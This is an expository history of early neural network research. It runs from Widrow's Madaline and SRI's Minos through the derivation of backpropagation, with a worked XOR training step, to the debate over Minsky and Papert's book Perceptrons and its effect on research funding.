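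The first layer can be trained because the trainer knows how the output unit combines its inputs. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) gives the example of five Adalines and a majority vote. If the required response is +1 and three of the five give −1, one of those three has to change. The training rule chooses the one whose sum is closest to zero, because it needs the smallest adjustment. If four give −1, the rule changes the two whose sums are closest to zero.

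The method worked well in simulations, although it could get stuck before reaching a solution. Ridgway, another of Widrow's students, found that showing the patterns in a fixed order could make the weights cycle, so the trainer had to present them in random order. Koford found in experiments that the capacity was about two patterns per adjustable weight, the same as for a single Adaline.

Widrow's group also built a Madaline with 1,000 weights, each stored in a resistor that the machine adjusted by electroplating. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, quotes Widrow's account of its first public demonstration. The machine made some very complex discriminations, and the group discovered only afterwards that about a quarter of its circuits were faulty. Training had adjusted the working parts to compensate.

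### Minos and the committee problem

The other group worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Rosenblatt visited it in about 1959, looking for engineers who could make better adjustable weights than his motors and potentiometers, and Charles Rosen and Ted Brain took up the problem. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the machine they built, Minos. One hundred lenses copied the image onto 100 photographic masks, each of which tested for one feature. The 100 on-off signals from the masks went to 66 threshold units through 6,600 adjustable weights, stored in magnetic cores. The units voted in groups of 11, one group for each of six outputs. The masks and the voting were fixed, so training could change only the weights between them.

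In an early test, the SRI group trained Minos on 75 slides showing 15 kinds of map symbol. It was still making about five errors per pass after 75 passes, when the projector broke down. The group tested it only on the training slides, so the result gives no evidence about generalisation.

Nils Nilsson, who led the theoretical work at SRI, called such a network a committee. *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements* (Nilsson, 1964), a research proposal, listed what the group knew about committees. A committee of *N* − 1 members with equal votes (or *N* members, if *N* is odd) can represent any classification of *N* points in a plane. The four stimuli of XOR therefore need at most three members. One responds if at least one input is on, one responds unless both are on, and one never responds, so the majority is right in all four cases.

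There was no comparable result for more than two inputs and no convergence theorem for training the members. Nilsson reported that several rules of thumb for training them had worked well in experiments. His list of unsolved problems included adapting the votes as well, which meant training two layers of weights.

Widrow's group and a group at SRI both tried to train networks with more than one layer. Widrow's 1962 procedure adjusted the first layer and changed the second only if no combination of first-layer changes gave the right output. He reported successes with three Adalines feeding a fourth, but had no general rule. Nilsson recalled that Rosen, at SRI, worked through one scheme after another by hand on squared paper, and none seemed to work.

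| Network | What changes the connections into the middle units | What changes the connections to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary perceptron | Nothing | Error correction |
| Four-layer perceptron | The order of the stimuli | Error correction |
| Rosenblatt's back-propagating procedure | Errors, assigned partly by chance | Error correction |
| Madaline and Minos | Errors, assigned to the units closest to their thresholds | Nothing |
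| Widrow's trials of 1962 | Errors, assigned to the units closest to their thresholds | Errors that the first layer cannot correct |

Widrow told Olazaran that this failure was the main reason he left neural networks. He moved to signal processing, where a single Adaline without its threshold proved very useful. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used the Widrow-Hoff rule to cancel echoes on long-distance telephone lines and to correct distortion in high-speed modems.

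### Smooth units and the chain rule

A small change to a threshold unit's weights usually has no effect on its output, so there is no slope to follow. The remedy was to replace the threshold with a smooth curve. The usual choice in the 1980s was the logistic function, which turns a unit's total input *u* into the output

*y* = *f*(*u*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*u*)

The output *y* is 0.5 when *u* is 0, about 0.98 when *u* is 4 and about 0.02 when *u* is −4. The slope, *f*′(*u*) = *y*(1 − *y*), is greatest at *u* = 0, where it is 0.25, and is close to zero at both ends of the curve.

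The curve relating a unit's output to its weighted sum also has to bend. A unit that passes on its weighted sum unchanged has a slope everywhere, but a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so a hidden layer of such units adds nothing to what the output could compute directly from the input.

With smooth units, the chain rule gives the derivative of the error with respect to every weight in the network. Let the error for one pattern be half the sum of (*t* − *y*)² over the output units. For any unit *i*, let δ*i* be the rate at which the error falls as the unit's total input *ui* rises.

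1. Raising the weight from unit *h* to unit *i* by a small amount raises *ui* by that amount times *yh*, the output of unit *h*. To reduce the error, the weight should therefore change by ηδ*i* *yh*.
2. For an output unit, δ = *f*′(*u*)(*t* − *y*). Apart from the slope, this is the Widrow-Hoff rule.
3. For a hidden unit, raising *ui* by a small amount ε raises its output by *f*′(*ui*)ε. If *wir* is the weight from unit *i* to a later unit *r*, the input to *r* rises by *wir f*′(*ui*)ε, and the error falls by δ*r* times that.

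Adding up these effects over all the later units gives

δ*i* = *f*′(*ui*) · Σ *wir* · δ*r*

This formula is the core of backpropagation. A hidden unit's δ depends only on the δ values of the units it feeds, so the calculation can start at the output and work back one layer at a time through any number of layers.

Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out that this backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass that produces the output. Estimating the derivatives by changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network would take a separate run for every weight. A network with 6,600 weights, as many as Minos had, would need 6,600 extra runs for each pattern instead of one backward pass.

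### One training step on XOR

The smallest layered example has two inputs, two hidden units H1 and H2, and one output unit. Each unit also has a bias, a weight from an imaginary unit that is always on, which takes the place of a threshold. Suppose the weights start as follows:

| Unit | Weight from first input | Weight from second input | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| H2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

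| Unit | Weight from H1 | Weight from H2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

Now turn both inputs on. The required output for XOR is 0. The forward pass goes like this:

1. H1 receives 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, so its output is 0.731.
2. H2 receives 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0, so its output is 0.5.
3. The output unit receives 0.6 × 0.731 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.339, so its output is 0.584.

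The output is too high by 0.584. The backward pass works out how much each unit should change:

1. For the output unit, the slope is 0.584 × 0.416 = 0.243, so δ = 0.243 × (0 − 0.584) = −0.142.
2. For H1, the slope is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, so δ = 0.197 × 0.6 × (−0.142) = −0.0167.
3. For H2, the slope is 0.25, so δ = 0.25 × (−0.4) × (−0.142) = +0.0142.

H1 pushes the output up, so its activity should fall. H2 pushes the output down, so its activity should rise. With a learning rate of 1, each weight changes by the δ of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the signal it carries:

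| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 to output | 0.6 | −0.104 | 0.496 |
| H2 to output | −0.4 | −0.071 | −0.471 |
| Output bias | 0.1 | −0.142 | −0.042 |
| Both weights and the bias of H1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | −0.017 each | 0.483, 0.383, 0.083 |
| Both weights and the bias of H2 | 0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | +0.014 each | 0.314, −0.186, −0.086 |

Another forward pass gives 0.519 instead of 0.584. Most of the improvement comes from the last layer, since changing that layer alone would have given 0.521. However, when only the first input is on, the output should be 1, and the new weights lower it from 0.566 to 0.503. As in a perceptron, corrections interfere with one another because the patterns share units, so training needs many passes through all four patterns.

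Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times. One network, with a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output, took 558 passes through the training patterns to learn the task. Only two runs failed, both in networks with two hidden units and no direct connections. A network that failed had reached a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error. It answered two patterns correctly and gave 0.5 for the other two, and further training only made its weights larger.

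A perceptron with a fixed "both on" unit learns XOR in 11 corrections if its values start at zero and the trainer shows it the first input alone, then the second alone, then both. The two training methods have different criteria for success, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But the smooth network needs most of its extra training to find a useful hidden unit, which the perceptron's designer had to supply.

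### Rosenblatt's objection still applies

The formula for δ*i* uses only what is available at the unit and its outgoing connections, so it satisfies Rosenblatt's local information rule. Backpropagation is also deterministic, so his Theorem 1 applies to it. If H1 and H2 had started with identical weights, they would have had identical outputs and δ values, and every correction would have kept their weights equal.

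In an interview that Liu quotes, Geoffrey Hinton recalled telling David Rumelhart that backpropagation could not work, because an argument in Rosenblatt's book showed that it could not separate identical units. The solution was to start with small random weights. In one experiment in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) drew them from between −0.3 and 0.3. Rosenblatt had made every correction partly random, but here only the starting weights are random. That is enough because a smooth unit responds to any difference in its weights, however small.

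Both methods use the sign of a unit's outgoing connection to decide which way the unit should change. Backpropagation also gives the size of the change, and it adjusts units that Rosenblatt's procedure ignored. In the example, H2 is already helping to lower the output. Rosenblatt's procedure would not have changed it, but backpropagation strengthens it.

Rosenblatt worried that the network might permanently lose a unit, and a similar problem can occur in gradient training. A logistic unit with a total input of −10 has a slope of about 0.00005, roughly 5,500 times smaller than at the midpoint, so training barely changes its incoming weights. If that happens for every pattern, the unit is practically lost. Small starting weights help because they keep units near the middle of the curve at first.

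Rosenblatt's Theorem 2 guaranteed that his method would eventually succeed, but set no time limit. Rumelhart and colleagues had no theorem that backpropagation would find a solution, but in their experiments it nearly always did, within hundreds or thousands of passes. They encountered local minima mainly in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections usually provided a way around them. For anyone who wants to use a network, these results are much better evidence than Rosenblatt's guarantee.

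Multilayer networks could also be trained without smooth units. In 1987 Widrow's group returned to the problem with a method for training several layers of threshold units. Winter and Widrow's *Madaline Rule II* presented it as an alternative for networks that backpropagation cannot train. After an error, the method takes the first-layer unit whose sum is closest to zero and temporarily reverses its output. If this reduces the number of wrong outputs, the method changes the unit's weights in that direction. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged and tries the next unit. This solves the credit-assignment problem by experiment, without derivatives or random corrections, but every candidate needs its own trial, and the method can also get stuck. Computers of the 1960s could have run it, so the lack of smooth units does not fully explain why nobody had trained two layers by then.

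### Several inventors

Researchers found the parts of this method several times, often without knowing of one another's work. Alexey Ivakhnenko, in Kiev, was training networks with many layers by the late 1960s, but without passing errors back. He fitted small polynomials of two inputs directly to the required output, kept the best ones and used their outputs as the inputs to the next layer. Each hidden unit was therefore trained to produce the final answer itself. This avoids the credit-assignment problem but cannot produce a unit that is useful only in combination with others.

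In 1967, Shun-ichi Amari in Japan proposed training pattern classifiers, including ones with hidden units, by gradient descent. In his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, Seppo Linnainmaa described an efficient way to calculate derivatives backward through any chain of computations. He was studying how rounding errors build up in computer programs, and he did not apply the method to neural networks. Control engineers had used closely related calculations since about the end of the 1950s to plan the best course for a system over time.

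Paul Werbos connected the backward calculation to learning machines. His 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis used what he called "dynamic feedback" to fit models that forecast political developments. Werbos told Olazaran that he had written a version for multilayer perceptrons in 1972, but that his doctoral committee did not think it substantial enough. He had also taken his ideas to Minsky in about 1970. Minsky told Olazaran that he remembered this, and that he had not thought the method practical because it was slow and tended to get stuck.

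David Parker rediscovered the method in 1982, and Yann Le Cun published a similar one in 1985. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986 through a short paper in *Nature* and a longer book chapter. The *Nature* paper credits Parker and Le Cun with independent discoveries but does not mention Werbos.

Werbos believed the idea had spread from him by word of mouth, though he did not accuse anyone of plagiarism. Rumelhart firmly denied it and told Olazaran he had never heard of Werbos until well after publishing. Nobody can now establish what people may have heard in conversation, but the similarity between the two methods is weak evidence of borrowing, because Parker and Le Cun also arrived at much the same method, which follows from the chain rule once someone decides to use smooth units.

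The *Nature* paper "Learning representations by back-propagating errors" says that the feature detectors in Rosenblatt's perceptrons are not true hidden units because their input connections are "fixed by hand". This description fits the elementary perceptron fairly well, although its connections were mostly random. It does not fit the perceptrons with variable connections from sensory to association units (S-to-A), which Rosenblatt covers in a chapter of the book that the paper cites.

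In the longer chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues also responded to Minsky and Papert, who had written in 1969 that they expected extending perceptrons to many layers to be "sterile", but that it was important to find out whether this was true. Rumelhart and colleagues praised their analysis of networks without hidden units, but concluded that their pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was "misplaced". The experiments support this conclusion for small problems. However, as Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged, they did not prove a convergence theorem for multilayer machines, which Minsky and Papert had mentioned as one possible answer.

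### What the hidden units learned

Parity was an obvious test, since it had been one of Minsky and Papert's hardest cases. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on parity problems with two to eight inputs. In one run with four inputs and four hidden units, the network reached a solution after seeing each of the 16 patterns 2,825 times:

| Inputs on | Hidden units on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
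| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden units count the inputs that are off, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their signals. This mirrors the counting network that Minsky and Papert had published in 1967, though Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that they had not known of such a solution before their network produced it. A person had to choose the thresholds in the 1967 network, whereas gradient descent reached an equivalent arrangement from random weights. This is direct evidence that useful features can come from training as well as from a designer, although a problem with four inputs is very small.

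An even more compact network, with only two hidden units, learned to decide whether a row of six inputs reads the same in both directions. In each hidden unit, the weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern produced a sum of zero. The weights for the three pairs were in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensured that no other pattern cancelled out. The solution extends to longer rows, but each additional pair needs a weight twice as large as the last. For a row of 20, the largest weight would have to be 512 times the smallest.

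Training covered every possible pattern for these networks, so they did not have to generalise. Rumelhart and colleagues tested generalisation with two family trees, one English and one Italian, which had the same structure and 12 people each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and had to name the right relative. After training on 100 of the 104 facts in the two trees, it answered the remaining four correctly.

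Every person had a separate input unit, so the inputs for any two people had nothing in common. After training, the hidden units that received these inputs responded to a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family, none of which appeared in the input. Corresponding people in the two family trees activated mostly the same hidden units, so facts about one family carried over to the other.

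In Rosenblatt's terms, training had changed the network's subjective similarity. This similarity depends on fixed wiring in an elementary perceptron and on the order of the stimuli in the four-layer one. With backpropagation, two stimuli come to share hidden units because treating them alike reduces the error. Four test questions are too few to measure how well this works, but the weights show what the network had learned.

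In the same year, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg gave a larger demonstration with NETtalk, a network that converted English text into instructions for a speech synthesiser. It took seven characters at a time as input and had 80 hidden units and 26 outputs. According to Widrow and Lehr, it produced accurate speech from unfamiliar text after about 50 passes through a transcript of 1,024 words.

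Training the hidden layer does not always help much. In Wiest's experiment with handwritten digits, fixed random layers already did well, and training both layers by backpropagation removed about two thirds of the remaining errors. Random features are adequate when many different ones each carry some information about the answer, but they are nearly useless when the answer depends on a few particular combinations of inputs.

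### Parity on a larger scale

Parity can still be hard for gradient descent to learn, despite the success with eight inputs. Suppose a network has to learn the parity of some unknown subset of *n* inputs from random examples, with required outputs of +1 and −1. For any weight, one part of the gradient does not depend on the required outputs. The other part is the average of the product of the required output and a quantity *g*, which depends only on the input pattern and the present weights. Only this average contains information about which subset is correct.

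There are 2^*n* possible subsets. The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all patterns, so they are uncorrelated with each other. It follows that the squared correlations of *g* with all the parities add up to the average of *g*². If the starting weights contain no hint about the subset, the correct one can expect a share of only 1/2^*n*. The typical size of the clue, relative to *g*, is the square root of that:

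| Inputs | Possible subsets | Typical size of the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 1/16 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1/1,000 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 1/10^15 |

With eight inputs, the gradient at the start differs noticeably depending on which subset of the inputs is correct, and the difference is especially easy to detect when training covers all 256 patterns. With 100 inputs, the gradient at the start is practically the same whichever subset is correct, and it would take about 10^30 examples to distinguish the difference from chance variation. Adding hidden units or layers does not avoid this problem, because the argument does not depend on the form of the network.

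The problem is much easier if the network has to find only three relevant inputs among the 100. There are 161,700 possible sets of three, so the clue is typically about 1/400 of the size of *g*, and a few hundred thousand examples should reveal it. A perceptron with random masks of three points would need roughly that many A-units to have a good chance of including the right set. By this estimate, training the hidden layer greatly reduces the number of units needed, but not the number of examples.

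This supports Minsky and Papert's view that fast learning needs prior structure. Gradient descent can find features that nobody designed, but only if partly correct features reduce the error a little. In the family trees task, a feature that encodes a person's generation reduces the error even before the network has learned anything about branches of the family. For parity, a feature that uses all but one of the relevant inputs is no more help than a feature that uses none of them.

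### Connectedness and the number of steps

Connectedness is hard for a perceptron because the network has to combine all its features in a single vote. Widrow and Lehr noted that small networks with feedback can often compute predicates of this kind. A network of threshold units can do it by spreading a mark through the figure:

1. Mark one black square, for example the first one in reading order.
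2. At every step, mark each black square that is already marked or has a marked neighbour. A single threshold unit per square can do this. It adds five times the square's own colour (1 for black, 0 for white) to the marks on the square and its four neighbours, and switches on if the total is at least 6.
3. When the marks stop spreading, check whether any black square is still unmarked. If so, the figure is in more than one piece.

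Each spreading unit has only six inputs, however large the retina is, but the number of steps grows with the size of the retina. On a 20-by-20 grid, a winding line can contain about 200 squares, so the mark needs about 200 steps to travel from one end to the other.

Rumelhart and colleagues showed that a network with feedback is equivalent to a layered network in which each time step becomes another layer with the same weights. The spreading network is therefore equivalent to a network of about 200 layers with very small features. Minsky and Papert's theorem still holds for a single vote, but a series of votes can decide whether a figure is connected without large features.

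Parity also becomes simple when a network can compute it one step at a time, since each step is just an XOR of the running result and the next input. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, but it can write out the running result after each input and read it back. If the training data includes these intermediate results, training can correct each one separately, so the network doesn't have to find the whole combination at once.

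## The dispute over Minsky and Papert's book

By the time hidden layers became trainable in the 1980s, many people believed that Minsky and Papert had proved neural networks hopeless in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and that research on them had stopped as a result. Readers can check most of the first claim in the book itself. The evidence about the book's effect on research is much weaker, consisting of interviews, a few funding figures and the order of events.

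### What the theorems imply for hidden layers

The order theorems limit what any weighted vote can compute over features that each depend on few points, whether a person wired those features or backpropagation trained them. Training a hidden layer therefore does not remove these limits if each of its units has few inputs.

Minsky and Papert's theorems still apply to a network with a single hidden layer unless some of its hidden units can receive input from much of the retina. In a network with more layers, units that receive input from smaller areas can be enough to avoid the limits. Popular accounts often miss this. *Between the Booms*, a column on the history of AI in Communications of the ACM, attributes the limits to having only one layer of weights and states that hidden layers eliminated them.

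Minsky and Papert did define a kind of perceptron whose hidden units can each depend on the whole retina. Each hidden unit in this Gamba perceptron, named after the Italian physicist A. Gamba, must itself be a threshold unit. The Gamba perceptron is a network with one hidden layer, and the order theorems do not limit this class, which includes Rosenblatt's elementary perceptron.

Minsky and Papert later wrote that almost nothing was known about what Gamba machines could do, but that they believed the machines could do little more than a low-order perceptron. They gave this opinion in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972), which reprinted part of a 1971 report from Project MAC, the MIT computing project that housed their research.

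Their own earlier results contradict this belief. The and/or theorem is about two conditions of order 1 that become very hard for a perceptron when both must hold. A Gamba perceptron needs only two hidden units for this, one for each condition, and an output unit that switches on when both are active. It can also solve the box puzzle with one hidden unit per box and compute parity with one hidden unit per point, as in their counting network of 1967. They may have been thinking of connectedness, for which they had no such shortcut, but the belief was wrong as a general statement about Gamba machines.

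### The "sterile" passage

The book's best-known remark about multilayer networks comes near the end, in a passage that Olazaran reproduces. Minsky and Papert had just explained that the perceptron was worth studying despite its severe limitations because it was linear, had an intriguing learning theorem, and was a clear and simple example of parallel computation. They saw no reason to suppose that any of these virtues would carry over to a version with many layers. Still, they considered it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They wrote that someone might find a powerful convergence theorem, or a profound reason why no interesting learning theorem existed for multilayer machines.

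Minsky and Papert present their view that multilayer machines would be "sterile" as a guess, and no theorem in the book supports it. The meaning of "sterile" is less clear. The passage is mainly about mathematical virtues, and both of the possible outcomes it describes are mathematical results, so they may have meant that multilayer machines would not lead to good theory. That would have been a reasonable guess, since backpropagation arrived without a convergence theorem. Most readers took them to mean that such machines were not worth building, and Minsky and Papert's opinion of Gamba machines suggests that they believed this too.

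The tone of the introduction encouraged the harsher reading. Minsky and Papert wrote that most of the literature on perceptrons was "without scientific value". They estimated that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with the model, generally with disappointing results, and said that larger machines or longer runs usually helped little. They described their motive as a "somewhat therapeutic compulsion" to stop a mistaken enthusiasm for holistic explanations from spreading to engineering and AI.

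But in the same introduction, Minsky and Papert denied opposing learning machines ("Exactly the contrary!"), which does not fit the image of a book written against them. They even defended the early enthusiasts, and thought the solemn experts who had complained about "exaggerated claims" were much more in the wrong.

### Block's reply

Block's 1970 review of the book is the nearest thing to an official reply from Rosenblatt's side. He admired its "mathematical virtuosity", as *Minsky & Papert’s “Perceptrons”* notes, but thought the book's title would seriously mislead anyone who wanted to learn about perceptrons in general. He compared Minsky and Papert to a ritual circumciser who throws away the baby, hands the father the foreskin and remarks that it will never amount to much.

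Block argued that Rosenblatt's group had studied the simple perceptron first because it was simple. He said that nobody thought it was a reasonable model of a brain, and that no existing perceptron could compete with a mouse. The convergence theorem was encouraging because it showed that even the simplest adaptive networks could improve. Block complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as the final structure, when the group regarded it as a "temporary handhold".

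Block also questioned the choice of test problems. People cannot see whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd or an even number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two winding patterns, only one of which is connected, and it is almost impossible to tell which by looking. Block thought Rosenblatt would be inclined to distrust a machine that did better than people on such tasks, because Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception.

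This answer works well for parity but less well for connectedness. People can easily see whether two ordinary shapes touch, and they can trace a winding pattern with a finger if they can't tell by looking. Rosenblatt himself had listed recognizing topological relations among the "most baffling impediments" to a perceptron that could form abstract concepts.

Block admitted that work on the four-layer perceptron had been difficult, but he concluded that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". He pointed to the four-layer perceptron's equations, Rosenblatt's newer networks with feedback and the brain models of Stephen Grossberg, a young mathematician at MIT. His conclusion was fair in 1970, since he could not name a multilayer network that had learned a hard task, and Minsky and Papert had no theorem showing that none ever would.

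### The argument over scale

Rumelhart and colleagues supplied the missing experiments in the mid-1980s and judged the pessimism of 1969 misplaced. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 with a new chapter in a reissue of their book. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) restated their defence for general readers. He wrote that the new results were all for "toy-sized problems" and that no theory showed the networks would still perform well at a realistic size. He expected them to "scale very badly", as brute-force search programs do.

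Papert's example was the network that had learned XOR in 558 passes. Each pass included four patterns, so the network had needed 2,232 presentations to learn a table with four rows. Learning to respond to just one of the two cases, "only the first input is on" or "only the second input is on", is much easier. The difficulty comes from making one network do both. Papert called this a cost of superposition. He pointed out that such costs can be arbitrarily large for perceptrons, and he wanted the builders of new networks to show that theirs would avoid them.

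It was reasonable to ask for this in 1988, when even NETtalk was a small network. But the theorem behind the warning does not apply to most of the networks Papert was criticising, because it assumes that each feature depends on only a few points, and a hidden unit in those networks usually received every input.

The warning was wrong as a forecast about useful tasks. By 1996 commercial machines were reading the amounts on cheques with neural networks from Bell Laboratories, and most systems now called AI are large trained networks, according to Communications of the ACM. Some tasks do scale very badly, such as finding the parity of many unknown inputs. Papert wanted researchers to ask which tasks a given network can do with few resources and which need many, instead of asking whether networks are good or bad. This was a better question than most of his opponents were asking, but he wrongly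 expected that most tasks of practical interest would need many resources.

### The standard story

Olazaran quotes a typical version of the story from 1988. In this version, Rosenblatt made exaggerated claims for the perceptron, Minsky and Papert exposed its limits, and research money moved almost entirely to symbolic AI, where programs manipulate symbols according to rules. Neural network research then languished until the early 1980s.

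Papert retold the story as a fairy tale. Cybernetics had two daughters, a natural one who built networks and an artificial one who wrote programs. When the rich Lord DARPA (the US Defense Department's research agency, called ARPA in the 1960s) arrived, the jealous artificial sister sent two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her rival. They brought back a heart as proof, but it was a pig's, and the natural sister, Snow White, survived. Papert admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind the book, but denied that he and Minsky had meant to kill anything. He blamed the culture of AI, in which researchers wanted one universal mechanism for intelligence and so read any limit on networks as proof that networks were universally bad.

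Minsky had been more willing to say that the book had stopped research on perceptrons. In 1981 he told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969, but that the book "put a stop to those". He thought it had been too thorough, because it left no easy problems for students. The phrase "set out to kill the perceptron", often quoted as Minsky's confession, is from Bernstein's narration. At a conference in 1988 Minsky reportedly regretted that the book had discouraged research. He consistently believed that the book had this effect, but he was not well placed to know why other people stopped writing papers.

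### Publicity in 1958

Early claims about the perceptron were overblown. In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research announced its support for the perceptron at a press conference in Washington. In a modest demonstration, an IBM 704 simulated a perceptron that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view, and was right in 97 of 100 trials. But the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". The *New Yorker* called it the first serious rival to the human brain.

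Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had gone about its work like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But he had encouraged the press himself by telling reporters that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. In 1959 he also wrote of a machine "capable of having original ideas".

The publicity turned some people against Rosenblatt. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the Navy's funding of Rosenblatt, told Olazaran that many people at MIT disparaged everything Rosenblatt did because they thought he mainly wanted press coverage. The publicity does not explain why the research declined, however, since the Navy began to fund a second programme, at Cornell in Ithaca, the year after the press conference.

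Symbolic AI received similar publicity. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. Charles Rosen, whose group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) also appeared in the article, thought much of the article was rubbish but remembered with some pleasure how much notoriety it had brought.

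### Who was left in 1969?

The order of events is the best evidence against the standard story. Olazaran interviewed many of the surviving participants in 1989 and found that two of the three main American groups had given up neural networks before the book came out:

| Group | What happened before the book | Reasons the members gave |
|---|---|---|
| Widrow, at Stanford University | Moved to adaptive filters and antennas in about 1965 or 1966 | They could not train several layers, and the filters worked |
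| Rosen and Nilsson, at SRI | Moved to a mobile robot, Shakey, in about 1966 | Money for Minos was running out, progress was slowing, and symbolic AI looked more interesting |
| Rosenblatt, at Cornell | Continued, but could not get money for a large project | – |

More than twenty years later, Widrow recalled losing enthusiasm around the time his student Hoff left for Intel, "about 1965 or 1966". Intel did not exist until 1968, so his dates are unreliable. But his group published its work on adaptive antennas in 1967, so its change of direction still came before Minsky and Papert's book.

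In March 1965 Nilsson and Richard Duda of SRI asked the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory, to extend its contract for research on adaptive networks. Their proposal described four years of intensive effort and a variety of achievements, as expected in a funding request. By Nilsson's account, the group decided within about a year that it had taken this work nearly as far as it could. A program by Larry Roberts at MIT had also impressed Duda and his colleague Peter Hart. It turned pictures of blocks into line drawings and matched them to stored shapes.

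The people Olazaran interviewed had some reason to play down the book, because neural networks were back in fashion by 1989. Widrow called its results "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his group had been studying. But even if he was being defensive, a book published in 1969 cannot have driven out people who left in 1966. Liu also argues that most researchers had gone by then, because they could not make their networks work on a larger scale.

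A defender of the standard story could reply that people knew the arguments before the book came out. In 1961 Minsky wrote that randomly connected networks could probably never recognise figures with two separate parts. He and Rosenblatt quarrelled about perceptrons at conferences before large audiences. Papert came to MIT in 1963, and he and Minsky began their joint project at about that time. They published an early form of the theory in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* in 1967. The former network researchers confirmed to Olazaran that many of the criticisms were well known by the mid-1960s.

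The influence was direct at SRI, where Minsky consulted a couple of times. When the group there turned to symbolic AI, it hired his former student Bertram Raphael to teach its members the programming language LISP. Rosen remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Rosen also recalled that persuading ARPA to pay for the robot took up to two years, partly because some people at ARPA disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background.

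Minsky's opposition may therefore have hastened SRI's departure. This claim is more plausible than the usual one about the book, but it still gives him too large a role, because the researchers already knew what was wrong. In 1961 J. K. Hawkins used XOR in a review article to explain the limits of networks without hidden units. He wrote that multiple layers could compute any function, but that nobody had found general criteria for teaching the intermediate ones, a problem Widrow's group failed to solve.

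### The money

Claims about funding are harder to check. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research throughout the 1960s, told Olazaran that the office could provide about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA supported symbolic AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie-Mellon. Rosenblatt never obtained money on that scale, and Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had been failing to attract more funding "well before" Minsky and Papert's book. Denicoff thought this was because Rosenblatt did traditional science and did not promise large practical benefits.

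Richard O'Brien, the head of biological sciences at Cornell, remembered larger sums. At a tribute in July 1971, he said Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year only a few years earlier, and that the money had "melted like summer snow". The Cornell programme had a staff of about twenty in 1963, which fits O'Brien's figure better than Denicoff's. Denicoff's figure may be for a typical single grant.

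O'Brien blamed the Mansfield Amendment to the military budget for 1970, which allowed the Pentagon to support only research directly relevant to a military need. The amendment and the book came at almost the same time, so Rosenblatt's loss of funding in his last years is not evidence for one cause over the other. There were older pressures too, as the growth of US science funding had slowed from about 1965 and Rosenblatt had never received a security clearance. Yovits attributed the lack of clearance to Rosenblatt's part in a peace movement during the Korean War.

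All of this evidence is testimony from people who were involved. It does not include a year-by-year record of Rosenblatt's grants, with the agencies' reasons for accepting or refusing his proposals. Such a record could show whether the decline began before 1969 and whether any official cited Minsky and Papert.

There is better evidence that Minsky and Papert cared about funding. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 perceptron researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and that he and Papert tried at that point to work out what such machines could do. Papert wrote that they were driven partly by seeing funds and energy go into misleading attempts at practical applications. He added that they had acknowledged this plainly in the book, although its introduction does not mention funding. These statements establish a motive to influence the agencies, but they are not evidence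 that the book did so. According to Olazaran, ARPA had already chosen symbolic AI.

### After the book

Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons when the book appeared, but Olazaran could find very little about his reaction to it. Rosenblatt's last perceptron, Tobermory, was named after a talking cat in a story by Saki and filled a large room at Cornell. It was supposed to see a mouse, hear it squeak and identify it as a mouse. He was also studying the transfer of memories between rats and a method for detecting planets around other stars. He died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

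If the book did harm, it was most plausibly by discouraging newcomers in these years. Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, wrote in 1989 that everyone who worked on neural networks in that period could attest to the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's campaign, and he recalled their hostility to his own discoveries. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, argued in 1976 that the lack of specific competing theories was evidence for their approach. According to Communications of the ACM, neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s.

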